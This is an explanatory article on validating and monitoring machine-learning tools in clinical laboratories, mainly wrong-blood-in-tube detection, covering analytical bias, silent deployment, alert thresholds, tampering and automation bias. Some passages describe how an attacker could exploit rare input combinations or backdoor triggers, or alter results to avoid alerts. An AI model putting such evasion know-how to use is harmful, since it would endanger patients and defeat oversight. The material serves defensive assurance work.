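Laboratory instruments are allowed small errors, and a model that combines several measurements receives all of those errors at once. In *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, Yesil, Talli and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their model distinguished 107 patients on wards for acute inflammatory illness from 104 outpatients, using blood counts and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a general marker of inflammation.

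The researchers altered the white cell count, platelet count and sedimentation rate by up to 7.7%, 6.7% and 31.6% respectively, amounts that laboratory quality standards would accept. They compared 26 combinations of these changes with the original data. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell from 90.6% on the original data to 87.8% for the worst combination, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

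This is only mildly reassuring, because the study was too small to rule out a meaningful loss of accuracy. The confidence interval for the worst combination ran from 75.9% to 96.6%. A bias that raised every patient's score by the same amount would not change the ranking or the AUC, but it would push more patients over the alert threshold. A hospital that repeats the test should therefore also count how many alerts appear or disappear.

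A WBIT model is probably least reliable when the hospital changes analysers. The model uses the difference between two samples, so a constant bias largely cancels out when the same instrument measures both. But if a new analyser reads average red cell volume 2 femtolitres higher than the old one, every patient's volume will seem to rise on the day of the change.

Suppose the difference between two samples from the same patient normally has a standard deviation of 1 femtolitre, and an alert goes off when the difference exceeds 4 femtolitres in either direction. If the differences are normally distributed, fewer than one correct pair in 10,000 would trigger an alert. After the change of analyser, about one in 44 would. The extra alerts would stop once patients' earlier results also came from the new analyser, which could take up to a month if the model compares samples up to 30 days apart.

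Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suggest also testing models with missing values, less precise measurements and different analytical methods. A model doesn't have to pass every test, as long as the hospital knows when to switch it off.

### Silent deployment and the alert threshold

In silent deployment, the model runs on live data, but its output doesn't affect care. This reveals problems that may not appear in stored data, such as results that arrive in the wrong order or a connection that drops at night. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive.

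Someone has to investigate those alerts to find out which are correct. If they confirm that a tube holds the wrong patient's blood, the laboratory must correct the record, even though the trial is meant to be silent. The hospital should decide in advance who will do this and how quickly.

The results below are invented. They are for a hospital that runs a WBIT model silently for 60 days on 400 eligible blood counts a day, or 24,000 in total. Each alert takes half an hour to investigate.

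| Score threshold | Alerts in 60 days | Confirmed swaps | PPV | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 5 hours |
| 0.97 | 100 | 8 | 8% | 50 minutes |
| 0.99 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 10 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.97 finds two more swaps but adds 80 alerts, which means 20 hours of work for each additional swap. Lowering it again to 0.90 finds another two but takes 125 hours for each. A laboratory that can spare an hour a day would choose 0.97.

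The silent run can't show how many swaps the model missed, because nobody investigates the 23,400 samples that scored below 0.90. Checking a few hundred of them at random would probably find no swaps, since swaps are rare. The hospital can get a rough estimate by adding simulated swaps to a copy of the data, though this method has the limitations described earlier.

### Going live and watching for change

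The hospital should keep its existing checks running after the tool goes live, so that staff can switch the model off without leaving samples and reports unchecked. Someone on every shift needs the authority to do this. The software should also warn staff if the model stops receiving data, because a model with no input raises no alerts, which can look as though it has found no errors.

The number of alerts is simple to monitor. In the example, the hospital would expect about 50 alerts in 30 days, and the count would usually vary between 36 and 64 by chance. A sudden rise could come from a new reagent, while a fall could mean that some of the data is missing or that someone has found a way to avoid being flagged.

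For imaging tools, the ACR runs a registry called Assess-AI. It uses a language model to extract the findings from radiologists' reports and compares them with the AI tool's output. Hospitals can then compare their figures with national ones. They can monitor thousands of scans this way, but the registry measures how often the tool agrees with radiologists, not how often it is correct. If a radiologist accepts the tool's wrong answer, the registry will count a match.

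Pacholec and colleagues describe another safeguard, the run-time monitor, which is extra software that rejects unsafe predictions. One type rejects inputs that look different from the training data, such as a newborn's blood count sent to a model trained on adults. It can reject good predictions or let bad ones through, and it would offer little protection against a result that someone had altered to look ordinary.

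The hospital should test the model again after any change that could affect it, including a new analyser, reagent or reporting format. It could use a fixed set of test cases, followed by a short silent run in which the model's output does not affect care. Language models need particular care because the supplier may update them without visibly changing the product. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad advise laboratories to record the exact model version and to standardise the prompt and the settings that control how much the model's answers vary.

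### What 3,000 correct releases prove

Suppose a hospital uses a model to release results automatically. Reviewers check 3,000 released results, chosen at random, and find none that the model should have held. If the true rate of wrongful release is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

When p is 0.1%, this chance is about 5%, and higher rates make it smaller. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of results checked is a quick way to estimate this limit, and it also gives the earlier limit of about 2% for the thyroid study.

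Even an error rate of 0.1% could matter, because a laboratory that releases 5,000 results a day might release up to five wrong ones. Showing that the rate was below 0.01% would take 30,000 checks with no errors.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every wrongful release. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. Reviewers who look only at the numbers will miss many swapped tubes, so this kind of check gives little information about mix-ups.

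The argument works because random errors hit the model's weaknesses only by chance. Suppose the model wrongly releases a combination of values that occurs naturally in one result in a million. A sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including it, and the weakness will hardly ever harm a patient by accident. But an attacker who discovers the combination can use it to get a false result released every time.

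Checking more results doesn't solve this. The hospital would need to check about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding the combination once, and it would never find a backdoor whose trigger doesn't occur naturally. Random checks could reveal tampering if it affected many results and the reviewers could recognise it. To find out whether someone could hide one chosen result, testers have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would.

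### Preparing for deliberate tampering

The hospital should start with a written threat model that lists who can alter a tube, edit a stored result, change the alert threshold or retrain the model, and what each person might want to hide. The hospital needs one test for an employee who has mislabelled a tube and can edit the record, and another for an outsider who has stolen a password.

Ordinary break-ins belong near the top of the hospital's list of checks. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), the neuroradiologist Reza Forghani warns about stolen passwords and about USB drives and image discs that can carry malware. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs SIIM's security committee, says in the same article that attacks on radiology departments have grown exponentially since 2000, but that there are no published data on successful ones. Without such data, a hospital can't calculate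 how likely an attack is and has to go by what each attacker could reach.

The hospital should next run attack tests on a copy of the system. For a WBIT model, these could be the tests proposed earlier, which use altered results and swaps between similar patients. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if the attacks fail, the system may still have weaknesses that the testers didn't find in the time they had.

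Other safeguards work even if the attacker fools the model. Authenticated messages make it harder to change a result on its way to the patient record. The ACR guidance calls for strong access controls and logging. The logs should cover changes to results, the model and its threshold, and the hospital should store them where the laboratory's administrators can't edit them. Someone also has to read the logs, and a daily list of results changed after release would be a good start.

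When a result looks suspicious, staff can measure the sample again on another analyser. If the new value differs from the record, someone may have altered the number, or the first analyser may have been faulty. If the values agree, the tube could still hold another person's blood, so staff need a fresh sample, drawn after a careful identity check. They should retest the original tube quickly, because blood cells change as it ages and laboratories don't keep tubes for long.

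The hospital also needs a procedure for suspected tampering. Staff should keep the tube, the analyser's original data, the messages, the logs and the model version. They should also stop the automatic release of results for the affected tests. They should tell the patient's doctor at once, but limit who else knows until investigators have secured the evidence. Restarting the model or correcting the record too early could destroy evidence.

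*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025), a white paper endorsed by the ACR and SIIM, recommends separate teams for command and technology during an attack, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. The teams should work out how far the attack has spread, check whether backups are usable, and contact law enforcement and insurers. The white paper also recommends regular training and simulations. A laboratory could use one of these exercises to practise finding the original of an altered result while the main system is down.

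### AI agents as security auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who can attack a machine-learning model. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions for four tests. It had to write the code, run the tests and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100.

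Three AI agents each audited six models three times, for a total of 54 runs. Three of the models classified breast tumours, and the other three predicted whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly. GPT-4o, an older model, completed 11 correctly. In five runs it stopped without submitting a report, in one it submitted an empty file, and in another it combined the results wrongly and reported a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84.

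Eighteen runs cost about $12 in model charges with Claude and $8 with GPT-4.1, and Claude could audit all six models in roughly 25 minutes.

These results show that agents can follow a detailed audit plan, but not that they can devise one. The instructions outlined each algorithm, so the agents didn't have to work out how someone might attack the model. The study covered only fairly simple models, not the neural networks that analyse images, and didn't test for poisoning.

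The score itself is also a weak basis for approving a model. Eniolade designed it, and nobody has independently reviewed it. It has four parts:

- resistance to small, deliberate changes in the input (35%)
- resistance to attempts to find out whose records were in the training data (25%)
- calibration (20%)
- distance from the point where the model's answer changes (20%)

A model that scores 80 or more receives the verdict "production". Suppose an attack reduces a model's AUC from 1.0 to 0.5, which is no better than chance. Eniolade writes that such a model would score near zero on the first part, but the published formula gives it 0.5 out of 1. If it did perfectly on the other three parts, its total would be

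(0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20) × 100 = 82.5

It would receive the best verdict even though the attack had made it useless. A hospital should look at each test separately and set a minimum for the ones that matter to its patients.

A perfect result on one test can also mean that the test was weak. Two of the audited models lost no accuracy when the agents altered their inputs. Eniolade acknowledges that these models may be robust, or that the simpler model used to plan the changes may have been too different from them. A person who understands the attack has to decide which explanation is more likely.

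### Whether human review is a safeguard

Hospitals often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, but that person may trust the software too much. Pacholec and colleagues define automation bias as excessive trust in a system despite contradicting evidence, such as the patient's history. They use the term "automation complacency" when people rely on a system so heavily that their own skills decline.

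Wrong suggestions from an AI system can greatly reduce a reader's accuracy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

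People can also trust software too little. In Farrell's experiment, staff who saw a WBIT model's predictions did worse than the model alone. Having staff review a good model's predictions can therefore make the final decisions less accurate.

Too many alerts cause alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts about prescriptions. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors were careless. But a doctor who correctly dismisses nine alerts may dismiss the tenth without reading it. These figures come from prescribing, and laboratory staff who see only one or two alerts a day may behave differently.

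When the tool works by raising alerts, reviewers see only the samples that the model flags. If someone alters a result so that it raises no alert, they won't see it. Reviewers can correct the model's false alarms, but to find the anomalies it misses, the hospital needs random checks, remeasurement or a separate rule.

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to a training copy of their work list. If they catch fewer on busy days, the model's threshold for flagging is probably too low. Asking reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the model's answer should reduce automation bias, although it takes more time.

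### An assurance file for a WBIT model

An assurance file collects the evidence so that someone who wasn't involved can decide whether to rely on the tool. The one below continues the example of the hospital with 400 eligible blood counts a day. Its results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Flags possible swaps in adult inpatients who had a blood count in the past 30 days. It doesn't cover first samples, children or patients transfused in the past 90 days. |
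| Harm from errors | A missed swap could lead to wrong treatment. A false alert costs half an hour of staff time and may mean another blood draw. |
| Action on an alert | Staff phone the ward and check the sample. The model can't cancel or change a result. |
| Local test | At a threshold of 0.97, it found 150 of 200 simulated swaps between patients on the same ward. |
| Stress test | Alerts rose sharply when average red cell volume shifted by 2 femtolitres. Staff must switch the model off when they change analysers. |
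| Silent run | 24,000 counts over 60 days produced 100 alerts, 8 of them correct. The true PPV is probably between 4% and 15%. |
| Attack test | When testers chose the most similar patient on the ward, it found only 60 of 200 swaps. It missed every result copied from the patient's previous count. |
| Extra safeguards | A separate rule flags results that match the previous count too closely. The laboratory compares patient records with the analyser's stored results every night. |
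| Monitoring | The quality team investigates if there are fewer than 36 or more than 64 alerts in 30 days. It runs 50 new simulated swaps every month. |
| Fallback | The shift supervisor can switch the model off. Ordinary delta checks always stay on. |
| Retesting | Required after a new analyser, reagent, software connection or model version. |
| Decision | Approved for finding accidental swaps, for one year. Staff must not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that nobody has tampered with a sample. |
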